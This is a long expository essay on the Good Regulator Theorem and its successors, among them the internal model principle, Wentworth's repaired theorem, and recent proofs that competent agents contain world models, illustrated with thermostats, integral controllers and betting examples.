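A mapping can also lose all the detail. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green sloped so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The hole's location is S, and the putter's angle, which can be anything from 60 to 120 degrees, is R. Since every angle works, the simplest regulator keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. A constant counts as a function of anything, so the putter is a model of the hole's location under the theorem, even though its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

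A constant action can be the only optimal one even when the choice of action matters, which it arguably doesn't on such a green. Suppose the r₁ column of the three-state table contained a in every row, and the other six cells contained six different outcomes. A regulator that always chose r₁ would reduce H(Z) to zero, and every other regulator would do worse. The mutual information between this regulator's action and the state is zero.

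Even when R does vary with S, the theorem doesn't specify how the regulator gets from one to the other. A regulator could run a detailed simulation, consult a list or use a piece of string to pull a lever, and p(R|S) could be the same in all three cases. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) distinguish being a model, or behaving like a coarse-grained version of another system, from having a model, which means having internal states that an observer can read as beliefs and that update accordingly. They prove a different theorem about having a model, whereas Conant and Ashby's is about being one.

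John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, made a similar complaint in 2021. A reader of Harwood's post quotes him as calling Conant and Ashby's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Modeling a system usually means working out its variables or structure from limited information, and Wentworth says their claim is false in that sense. The regulator in their proof has S from the start, so it doesn't need to work anything out.

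### Streets full of garbage

As the regulator with the always-wrong sensor showed, a predictable outcome can still be a bad one. Online discussions of the theorem give the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage and which has a festival one week in five. If the council sends out cleaning crews, the streets end up clean in ordinary weeks but full of garbage in festival weeks. If the council does nothing, the outcome is more predictable, but the streets are full of garbage every week.

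Sending crews every week gives an outcome with 0.72 bits of entropy, while doing nothing gives zero, so a council that does nothing is an optimal and simple regulator. A council that sent crews only in festival weeks, when they make no difference, would also be optimal and, by the paper's definition, just as simple.

Thobani reports a possible defence that a reviewer suggested. Conant and Ashby may have thought that the hard part was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that the regulator could then choose where that range should lie. This fits Ashby's first table game, where R could guarantee any of the three outcomes, but it does not fit the city, where the only outcome the council can guarantee is garbage.

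Conant and Ashby could have kept their original definition, with its set G of good outcomes. The idle council would then rightly fail, but so would every other council, because none can keep the streets clean through a festival. A version of the theorem would still hold and would be easier to prove. If every state has at least one action with a good outcome, a designer can choose one such action for each state, and the resulting list is a mapping from S to R. This version rules out a council that consistently leaves garbage in the streets, but it makes the regulator no more of a model than before.

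### What the regulator can sense

The proof assumes that the regulator can tell the states apart, because it lets the regulator adjust its behaviour in each state separately. With a noisy sensor, the conclusion can fail. Suppose S is a fair coin toss, R is the regulator's guess, and Z records whether they match. If the sensor is right nine times in ten, the lowest entropy of Z the regulator can achieve is 0.47 bits, and only by always copying the sensor or always reversing it. Either way, the same state can lead to either guess, so no optimal regulator here is a function of S. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge.

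Conant and Ashby distinguished error control, which Ashby had illustrated with the thermostat, from cause control, in which the regulator senses the disturbance itself. A cow uses both. If an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the cow's brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the reading rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold and the body has already responded. The cow also has an error-controlled reflex, in which a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood has cooled, but this is only a reserve.

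Conant and Ashby considered error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error always remains and the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), can never reach zero. They concentrated on cause control, though they held that the theorem applies equally well to both. In their account of error control, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator R through the system S, so R can still be a function of S.

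Harwood illustrated the theorem with a thermostat, taking S as the outside temperature and Z as the room temperature. In the comments, Richard Kennaway objected that a room thermostat measures Z, not S, so its behaviour forms a loop that the theorem's diagram does not contain. Harwood answered that the diagram showed a single time step and that many copies could be linked to represent a longer period. Kennaway was not convinced, because time is continuous and a room thermostat has no time steps. According to another comment in the thread, even in the linked version the arrow into each action should come from the previous outcome, not from S.

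Kennaway is right about the thermostat. It does the same thing on a freezing day as on a mild day with a window open, provided the room is at the same temperature and the heater was already in the same state. Its action depends on what has happened to the room, and the weather outside may be only one cause of that.

Kennaway went too far in suggesting that every control system senses the variable it controls, since the cow's skin does not sense the temperature of its blood. But he gave a good reason to doubt that error control is inferior in practice. Cause control can be perfect in principle, but only if the regulator senses every cause that matters. A heating system that never measured the room would need to know the outside temperature, how well the walls conduct heat, how much power the heater delivers, how many people and pets are inside, and every other influence, including any its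 designer had not thought of. A thermometer in the room registers their combined effect. Kennaway's example of precision control is a commercial device that senses only the actual temperature and adjusts its output according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. He found no sign of a model of the surroundings in its manual.

The theorem also takes the probabilities of S as given. Conant and Ashby allow them to drift slowly, so that the best mapping drifts too and the regulator becomes what they call a time-varying model. They do not consider a regulator whose own actions change the probabilities, such as a computer that heats the data centre it is supposed to cool. A change that lowers entropy in one state could then make other states more or less common, so the lemma's argument no longer holds as stated. S is also, by definition, the rest of the system,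 so even a regulator that satisfies the theorem perfectly is only a model of everything except itself.

### What the authors conceded

Conant and Ashby anticipated several of these objections. They warned near the beginning that their title needed qualifications. After the proof, they wrote that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the systems being regulated), and that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. The coin-tossing regulator is one of the exceptions they had already acknowledged.

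Conant and Ashby found no natural limit to what counts as a model. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a hundredth of the size of the original. A relief model of Switzerland might exaggerate the heights, and an underground railway map might get only the connections right. Mathematical definitions of isomorphism varied just as much, and Conant and Ashby acknowledged that an author might seem able to make almost any claim true, including the one in their paper's title, by adjusting the definitions. They still believed they had found one case worth stating as a theorem.

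Conant and Ashby stated the conditions, but their discussion claims more than they proved. They wrote that success in regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built", whether deliberately or as a by-product of improving the regulator. The proof does not support this, because it compares finished regulators and does not deal with how anyone builds them. The model it delivers can be as simple as a putter at a fixed angle.

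### The step to the brain

Conant and Ashby's boldest conclusion was that the brain "must" model its environment, which they wrote was no longer open to question. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" that would measure how efficiently the brain models its environment, much as hydraulic engineers can measure how efficiently the heart pumps.

Other researchers have since relied on the theorem for similar claims. Thobani's examples include a 2013 paper by Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada, who cite it as proof that the brain needs internal models. They mean models that can simulate possible futures, which is far more than the theorem establishes. In robotics, a 2020 paper of advice for new graduate students cites the theorem to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

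The brain does not meet the theorem's conditions. It receives partial and noisy signals about its surroundings, not S itself. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring than their rivals, which does not require minimising any entropy. The theorem does not cover regulators that are merely good enough. Conant and Ashby also claim in their abstract that the brain must form models "in learning", but their proof does not include learning.

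Even if a brain met all the conditions and had no needless randomness, the theorem would require only that it respond to each state of its surroundings in one fixed way, as a reflex does.

Artificial life researchers have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and Virgo and colleagues cite these as a sign that the theorem does not easily extend beyond its original setting. They cite, among others, Valentino Braitenberg, who described simple vehicles that can steer towards a lamp because their light sensors drive the wheels directly. If such a vehicle's wheel speeds depend only on where the lamp is, the vehicle is a model of the lamp's position in Conant and Ashby's sense, so it does not refute their theorem. But no part of the vehicle could simulate a future, so it undermines psychologists' use of the theorem.

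The brain may well build models, and there are better reasons to think so than Conant and Ashby's theorem. People can plan a route through a town they left years ago, for example, which requires stored information about things they can no longer sense. Nothing in the theorem's set-up requires such information, but Wentworth's repaired version and the internal model principle of control theory both add requirements of roughly this kind.

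## When success does force an internal model

Six years after Conant and Ashby's paper, the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter result, the internal model principle. They showed that if a controller completely removes every disturbance of some kind, and continues to do so when the system it controls changes slightly, it must contain a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that kind. Such a mechanism is a "model" in a more demanding sense than a mapping from states to actions, because it has to match how the disturbance behaves over time. Later theorists have looked for other kinds of success that would force a regulator to contain a model, such as coping with unknown future tasks or achieving many different goals.

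### A controller that copies its disturbance

Consider a quantity y that a controller has to keep at zero:

y′ = −y + u + d.

Here y′ is the rate at which y changes, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance with a constant value of 1. For example, y could be how many degrees too warm a room is, and d the effect of a machine left running. With no controller, y settles at 1.

A proportional controller responds to the present error. If u = −9y, the equation becomes y′ = −10y + 1, and y settles at 0.1. Some error has to remain, because at y = 0 the controller would do nothing and the machine would warm the room again. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 reduces the error to 0.01 but can't eliminate it.

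An integral controller accumulates past error. It has an internal state w, which changes at the rate w′ = ky for some positive k, and its action is u = −w. While the room is too warm, w rises. The system comes to rest only when y = 0, and then w = d = 1. The controller's internal state now equals the disturbance, which it has never measured. If someone switches on a second machine and d rises to 2, w also rises to 2.

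A controller with u permanently set to −1 would also remove the error, but only while d is exactly 1. A controller that measured d and subtracted it would leave an error of 0.05 if the cooling unit delivered 5 per cent less than ordered. The integral controller would still remove the error, by raising w to about 1.05. So w records the correction the controller must order, which equals d only when the cooling unit is accurate.

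The internal model includes an equation as well as this number. Once the error is zero, w satisfies w′ = 0, as does any constant disturbance. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes this equation as the internal model that can generate any constant signal. The equation is built into the controller, and the error supplies the particular value.

A controller with the wrong law can do worse than no controller at all. Suppose the disturbance is d = sin t. Under integral control with k = 1, y swings between −1 and 1. With no controller it would stay within about 0.71 of zero, and the proportional controller with a gain of 9 keeps it within about 0.1. To remove the error completely, the controller needs an oscillator with exactly the same frequency as the disturbance. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) gives a modern version of the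 result, in which a controller that keeps the system stable achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains p copies of the mechanism behind the disturbances, where p is the number of outputs to regulate.

The principle also implies that the commercial controller Richard Kennaway offered as an example of control without a model does contain a model of constant disturbances, because it responds to accumulated past error and is therefore an integral controller. The model is very simple, consisting of one number and the assumption that the number won't change.

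The principle applies only to perfect regulation. If a small error is acceptable, a proportional controller with a high enough gain is sufficient, and it has no internal state. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds that the classical theorem covers linear systems, and that nonlinear ones need further assumptions about their structure. *Regulation without calibration* calls an exact internal copy of the outside signal unrealistic in practice and explores how far engineers can relax that requirement.

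### A Bayesian that ignores its observations

The integrator's state matches the disturbance. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects this kind of matching to the idea that a controller has beliefs about the disturbance. It uses a version of the principle with discrete steps and three components. The environment produces disturbances, and nothing else affects it. The plant is whatever needs regulating, and the controller observes the plant and acts on it.

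In their definition, one system models another if a map from the modelled system's states onto the model's states respects the dynamics. This means that updating the modelled system and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then updating the model. The map may lose detail, but it must remain correct from each step to the next, whereas Conant and Ashby's mapping had to hold for only a single round.

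The standard theorem makes three assumptions about how these components behave:

- From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters its target states and never leaves them.
- Once it is there, the controller's next state depends only on the controller's present state.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one combination of plant and controller states.

Under these assumptions the controller models the environment. The integral controller is an example, except that it approaches its target gradually instead of reaching it in finitely many steps. When d = 1 the rest of the system settles at y = 0 and w = 1, and when d = 2 it settles at y = 0 and w = 2. Baltieri and colleagues find the third assumption hard to justify. They prove that without it, the controller models the full system of environment, plant and controller.

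The second assumption is also strong. Ashby's thermostat must keep responding to the temperature even inside its permitted range, so the theorem does not cover it. Baltieri and colleagues make the same point about any controller that has to react to noise to stay within a margin of error.

To get from a model to beliefs, Baltieri and colleagues interpret each controller state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that map to it. Suppose the environment cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, pushing the plant left in odd states and right in even ones. A controller that alternates between two states can cancel every push. They interpret its first state as the belief that the environment is in state 1 or 3, and its second as the belief that it is in 2 or 4. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and Baltieri and colleagues prove that the beliefs update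 consistently with a version of Bayes' rule for such sets. The controller therefore has a model in the sense of Virgo and colleagues, though a very limited one.

The interpretation requires the Bayesian reasoner to observe the complete state of whatever it models, because every system in this framework exposes its entire state to the systems connected to it. Yet a controller that observed the environment in state 3 would ignore the observation and still move on to the belief "2 or 4", although 3 always leads to 4. Baltieri and colleagues keep this consistent by attributing to the reasoner a blurred model of the environment, in which state 3 can lead to either 2 or 4.

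This happens because the theorem applies only after regulation has succeeded. In the room, the integrator acquires its information about the machine before then, while w is climbing from 0 to 1. The theorem also allows the empty models that Conant and Ashby's theorem allowed. Any system can be mapped onto a single point, so a controller with one state, like Thobani's putter at a fixed angle, satisfies the definition. Francis and Wonham's setting avoids this problem when different disturbances need different corrections, as they do in the warm room.

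### A memory for unknown tasks

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth's repair of the 1970 theorem, separates the evidence from the decision. A regulator first receives data X about the system S. It stores some of the information in a memory M and then loses access to X. Later, a second input Y determines the regulator's task, and the regulator must act on M and Y alone.

Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility and that its memory, M, contains as little information as this allows. He also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data justify different probabilities for S, the best action differs in at least one task. He proves that M must then be equivalent to the posterior distribution (the probabilities of the states of S given X) and contain nothing else.

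The proof has two halves. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best for every task, so a memory that distinguished between them would be larger than necessary. If they lead to different posteriors, some task calls for different actions, so a memory that didn't distinguish between them would sometimes cause a mistake.

Suppose a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and X consists of three readings from a sensor that is right four times in five. Someone then offers the regulator a ticket that pays £1 if the coin shows heads. The ticket's price, Y, can be 10p, 50p or 90p.

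| Readings of heads | Possible sequences | Probability of heads | At 10p | At 50p | At 90p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.985 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | Buy | Buy | Decline |
| 1 | 3 | 0.20 | Buy | Decline | Decline |
| 0 | 1 | 0.015 | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Each row has a different pattern of best decisions, so the memory needs four states. It can discard the order of the readings, which reduces its content from 2.76 bits to 2.00. If the ticket always cost 50p, a single bit recording the majority reading would be enough, and the regulator could also discard the difference between near certainty and fair confidence.

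This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model. The regulator has to work out the state of the system from imperfect evidence and keep the result for later use. Because success is measured by expected utility, a regulator also can't succeed by leaving the streets predictably full of garbage. Wentworth was unsure whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would still work when the goal is to minimize entropy, since a decision in one situation can then affect which decision is best in another. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later dealt with that case.

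The repaired theorem depends heavily on the memory being minimal. A regulator with plenty of storage could keep all three readings in order and calculate the odds when the offer arrived. It would make the same decisions, but its memory would be a record of the evidence, not just a posterior. The theorem also covers only exactly optimal regulators, so it doesn't establish what a fairly good one must remember.

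### Regulation as compression

Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. This approach doesn't need probabilities for the disturbances or assume that the system is linear. The world's output is a string x. Its complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so a long run of zeros has low complexity and a random string has high complexity.

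Ruffini judges the regulator by comparing this output with the one the world would produce if the regulator sent only zeros. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler, and the reduction in complexity is the gap Δ. He says R contains a model of W if knowing R makes the shortest description of W shorter. The number of bits saved is the mutual algorithmic information M(W:R), the counterpart for individual programs of mutual information between random variables.

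His main theorem gives each pair of programs a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length, much as AIXI does with its hypotheses. After someone observes x, the probability of any particular pair is at most

C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. The world must be at least about as complex as its own unregulated output, since running it on its own produces that output. A world and a regulator that share little information therefore need a long joint description, which makes the pair improbable. If the regulator reduces the complexity from 1,000 bits to 100, Δ is 900. A pair that shares only 880 bits gets a factor of 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

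Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world. This does not follow from the bound on individual pairs. A machine could print a long random string unless someone holds down a button, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that holds down the button creates a large gap, but its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits of information with the machine. Each such machine is very improbable, as the theorem requires, but there are roughly 2^Δ of them, one for every random string, and their combined probability does not shrink as each one's does.

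The theorem therefore penalises individual explanations but doesn't rule out the whole class of regulators that succeed without a model of the system. It also has the same weakness as the entropy criterion. An error that stays at 0.1 forever is about as easy to compress as one that stays at zero, so Ruffini's measure hardly distinguishes the proportional controller from the integral one.

### Reading a model out of a policy

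The most direct successor to the 1970 claim is *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The paper proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and gives a procedure for extracting that knowledge from the agent's choices.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state, and the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent can reach every state from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's policy is a rule that selects an action for any goal and history. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ)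 times the highest achievable probability.

Richens and colleagues define a model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error. To extract the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′, an examiner gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For each goal, the agent must make a certain number of attempts, returning to s and taking action a each time. Its first move commits it either to having at most r of the attempts lead to s′ or to having more than r do so.

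Suppose p is 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so an optimal agent bets on more than two. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so the agent switches to betting on "at most r" when r reaches 3. The examiner can infer from the switching point alone that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at r = 30, which places p between about 0.296 and 0.306. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. For example, if δ were 0.5, the agent could switch at r = 2 in the ten-attempt case, because its 0.38 chance of winning would be more than half the optimal agent's 0.62.

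The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate p̂:

$$|\hat p - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.069. This bound shrinks as the agent achieves deeper goals, even if its failure rate stays the same. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for the same n and δ is 0.0047, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without knowing much about unlikely accidents.

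Goals that concern only the next step do not force an agent to have a model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent optimal only for such goals places no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows why a single long-term goal does not force a full model either. An optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full list of transition probabilities has 2,000 entries. Like the Touchette–Lloyd bound, this result gives the amount of information but does not specify its form.

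Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment of that size. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour and failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that if an agent is competent at a wide range of long tasks, its policy contains information about how its actions change the world. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the agent uses the information to plan. A vast list of goals and correct responses would satisfy the theorem equally well. The theorem is also consistent with Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, which steer towards a lamp and do little else.

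### Weaker agents and hidden states

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random, provided δ is below one half. If δ were one half, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also finds simpler test goals, in which the examiner asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). The agent's two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

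Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Even if every state looks the same, the agent can complete the test goals by moving at random, since there is no time limit. Only its opening bet requires knowledge. He concedes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The theorem establishes what a competent policy contains but doesn't show that an agent could acquire one, and it is unclear how an agent that can't tell states apart could learn the right bets.

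*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with an average over a set of test goals. Its argument also begins with bets. If one side of a bet has a 75 per cent chance of winning, an agent whose success rate is within 5 per cent of the best possible can choose the wrong side at most 7.5 per cent of the time. Nearly even bets reveal much less, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the agent's success rate.

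The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose two equally common histories have opposite best bets at these odds. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories has to make the same bet. It will be wrong half the time on average, and its success rate will be a third below the best possible. Any agent that does better must remember which history occurred. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this result doesn't require optimal decisions or a minimal memory, but the agent has to remember only the distinctions that improve its score on the tests. Nayebi also shows that an examiner who recovers the transition probabilities learns the likely effect of each action, but in general can't tell from them what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

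In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that a non-optimal policy that considers only the current state and the goal must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who require competence only up to a chosen depth, but that requirement becomes harder to meet as the depth increases. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition.

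Their limit on the error is often tighter, but it does not always improve much with depth. Here are the two limits for p = 0.3:

| Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.065 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0068 | 0.026 |

The older limit is better for a fairly unreliable agent with very deep goals. Lu and colleagues' certification procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input, so an engineer can use it to check whether an agent understands a known part of its environment, but not to certify what the agent knows about an unfamiliar part.

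### Whether the agent is in its own model

The theorem by Baltieri and colleagues comes closest to describing an embedded agent, since the controller models a system that includes the controller. But the map from the full system to the model keeps only the controller's state. When the integrator is at w = 1, its "belief" about itself is that w = 1, which is true only because the state stands for itself. No separate part of the controller represents the controller. The model also omits how the controller would react to an error, because the theorem covers only the states in which regulation has already succeeded.

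Under Wentworth's theorem, a regulator may have to remember facts about itself if the system S includes them. Suppose a delivery robot discovers during a morning test that its left wheel slips. If its later tasks include routes where a slipping wheel matters, an optimal minimal memory must retain this information. But the theorem applies to the wheel just as it would to an icy road, and it assumes that the regulator's decisions do not affect the probabilities of S. Ruffini's measure does not single out self-knowledge either, because the mutual information between the regulator and the world is the same in both directions.

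The agents of Richens and colleagues are dualistic, in that the states belong to the environment and the policy is a function outside it. A designer could include a robot's battery level among the states, and a robot competent at long journeys would then have to know how its actions drain the battery. But the designer could not include a state in which the robot has permanently broken down, because every state has to be reachable from every other and no action leads back from that one. Nayebi and Lu and colleagues make similar assumptions, so their theorems also exclude an agent that can destroy itself.

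Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don affect whether it achieves its goals. A self-model is therefore necessary only if some task depends on it. Asking an agent to bet on its own behaviour doesn't create such a task. If the agent bets that it will turn left at the next junction, it can win by turning left, which requires it to remember the bet but not to understand how it makes decisions.

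## Regulators that regulate themselves, and who draws the boundary

*Design for a Brain* examines regulators that regulate themselves. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, but Ashby's homeostat controlled only the positions of its own four magnets. An animal also regulates itself, since its essential variables, the ones it must keep within bounds to survive, are part of its own body. If one of them goes too far out of bounds, the regulator dies along with what it was regulating.

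Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always interpret a successful self-regulator as having a model of its surroundings. This suggests that a self-regulator may not need a model of itself. But the observer first has to decide where the regulator ends, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. Biologists, neuroscientists and AI theorists have each looked for ways to settle some of these questions without relying on the observer.

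### Two machines and a set of good states

Virgo and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as two machines that run in discrete steps. The agent has a set of states X, a function r that gives its action in each state, and a function u that gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set of states Y and a function e that gives its next state and the sensor reading from its present state and the agent's action. In each step the agent acts, the environment changes state and produces a reading, and then the agent changes state. Together they form a deterministic system whose state is a pair (x, y).

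The goal is a set G of good pairs. For a thermostat, G contains every pair in which the room's temperature is acceptable, whatever state the thermostat is in. For an organism, G contains every pair in which the essential variables are within their limits, whatever state its surroundings are in.

A good pair can lead to a bad one at the next step. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a regulating set R, which must be non-empty, lie inside G and be forward-closed, meaning that a system in R now will still be in R at the next step. So a system that starts in R never leaves G. An agent counts as a good regulator if at least one such set exists. This standard is generous, because every starting point outside R may lead to a bad pair.

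The beliefs come from R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

Someone who sees only the agent's state x, and knows that the system is in R, can conclude that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). Virgo and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the agent. To count as beliefs, these sets also have to change sensibly as readings arrive. If the environment is somewhere in a set B, and the agent takes action a and receives reading s, the states that remain possible are

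update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}.

The belief map ψ is consistent if, for every state x and reading s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The belief that goes with the agent's next state must include everything that is still possible. It may include more, so the agent can forget, but it can't rule anything out without evidence.

The goal becomes a second map, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ G}, which lists the environment states acceptable when the agent is in state x. According to the theorem, R is a regulating set for G exactly when ψ is consistent, ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, and at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. The proof mostly restates conditions on R as conditions on ψ. For example, R is forward-closed exactly when every environment state the agent considers possible leads to one that its next belief includes.

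The theorem works in both directions, so a designer who finds beliefs that update consistently and always stay within the goal has proved that the regulator will never fail from the corresponding starting points. Unlike the theorem of Baltieri and colleagues, it doesn't require the agent to see the complete state of what it regulates. Its main restriction is that it doesn't allow for chance, so any disturbance has to come from the environment's own state. Virgo and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the theorem to allow several possible next states, but not to add probabilities.

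### A thermostat with beliefs

Suppose a room can have five temperatures, 1 to 5, of which 2 to 4 are acceptable. The temperature rises by one at each step while the heater is on and falls by one while it is off, stopping at the ends of the scale. The sensor reports the new temperature. The thermostat switches the heater off when the reading is 4 or more and on when it is 2 or less.

If the heater is on at 2, the system moves to on at 3, then off at 4, off at 3, and back to on at 2. These four pairs form the regulating set. The belief is therefore {2, 3} when the heater is on and {3, 4} when it is off. They update as follows:

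| Heater | Belief | Reading | Temperature still possible | Next state | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | {2, 3} | 3 | {3} | On | {2, 3} |
| On | {2, 3} | 4 | {4} | Off | {3, 4} |
| Off | {3, 4} | 3 | {3} | Off | {3, 4} |
| Off | {3, 4} | 2 | {2} | On | {2, 3} |

In every row the next belief includes the true temperature. The first reading shows that the temperature is exactly 3, but the thermostat can't store that in its one bit of memory. It stays on, and "on" stands for "2 or 3".

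If the thermostat waited until 5 to switch off, the room would get too hot in every cycle, so no regulating set would exist. The beliefs would fail too. The heater would be on at 4, so the belief for "on" would have to include 4. The next reading would be 5, so the belief for "off" would have to include 5, which is outside the goal.

The original thermostat has a weakness too. If someone turns it on in a room already at 4, the temperature reaches 5 before the heater switches off, and the attributed belief, "2 or 3", is false. The beliefs can't be false while the system stays in R, because the observer built them from R.

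Now suppose an animal regulates only itself. It lives on a shore where food is available every other hour. Its reserves are its only essential variable and can be 0, 1 or 2 units. An hour with food adds a unit, up to the maximum, and an hour without food uses one up. The animal dies at 0. It always eats when it can, so it has no decisions to make.

The goal is a reserve of at least 1, defined without reference to the shore. An animal with one unit left will survive only if there is food in the coming hour, while an animal with two will survive either way. With the largest regulating set, the observer therefore attributes the belief "there is food now" to the animal with one unit and no opinion to the animal with two. The attributed model is of the shore, even though the animal is regulating its own internal state.

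The animal does nothing with this belief, because it would try to eat anyway. The belief is a condition for survival that the observer has read into the animal's state. The theorem doesn't address whether anything in the animal uses it.

### Doorstops and detectives

Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as the extreme case. It has one state, one action and one possible reading, so its belief is always the whole of R. They accept that the doorstop has a model under the theorem, and that there is little reason to take that model seriously. The theorem has no exceptions because it allows models as trivial as this one.

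They put a detective at the other extreme. She eliminates suspects one by one, so the beliefs attributed to her change with almost everything she learns. They describe her as highly intertwined with her environment but do not yet have a way to measure this. Mutual information would be a rough measure. Over a full cycle, the thermostat's state carries half a bit of information about the temperature, while the doorstop's state carries no information about anything.

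Conant and Ashby told designers that work on a model could not be wasted. Virgo and colleagues don't conclude this from their own theorem, because someone can design a doorstop without a model of the door. The model in their theorem can describe any environment in which the agent would succeed, even an imaginary one.

### Three choices left to the observer

The theorem takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. Apart from a technical difference in the order the machines respond, nothing in the definitions makes one of them the agent. An observer could equally treat the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment. The same four pairs then describe the room's beliefs. At 2 the room "believes" that the heater is on, at 4 that it is off, and at 3 that it could be either.

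The observer also chooses the goal, G. If G contains every possible pair, no system can leave it, so every agent is a good regulator of something, and the term means little until someone restricts G. For a robot, the designer's specification can restrict it. For an organism, Virgo and colleagues regard the goal as a convenient fiction that stands in for a biologist's knowledge, or guesses, about its evolutionary history.

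The remaining choice is the regulating set R, which matters whenever more than one set qualifies. Suppose all five temperatures were acceptable. R could still be the cycle of four pairs, which would give the thermostat the same beliefs as before. R could also be all ten pairs, and then the thermostat's beliefs would rule out no temperature in either state, though its behavior would be the same.

These choices have limits. No consistent set of beliefs could make "on" mean only "3 or 4", because the thermostat also has the heater on at 2 in every cycle. Virgo and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer takes, but that the patterns that make the stance work are real.

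Second-order cybernetics had made the general point long before. Ashby wrote that much of the theory of organization would concern properties "not intrinsic to the thing" but relational between observer and thing. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, quote him and add a numerical example. A system has four states, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 at first, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 later. The entropy depends on which states the observer groups together:

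| States the observer distinguishes | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂} | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| {a₁, b₁} and {a₂, b₂} | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The same change makes the system more orderly under the middle description and less orderly under the other two. This is awkward for Conant and Ashby, who judged a regulator by the entropy of its outcomes. If a regulator caused this change, whether it had improved matters would depend on how someone had sorted the outcomes.

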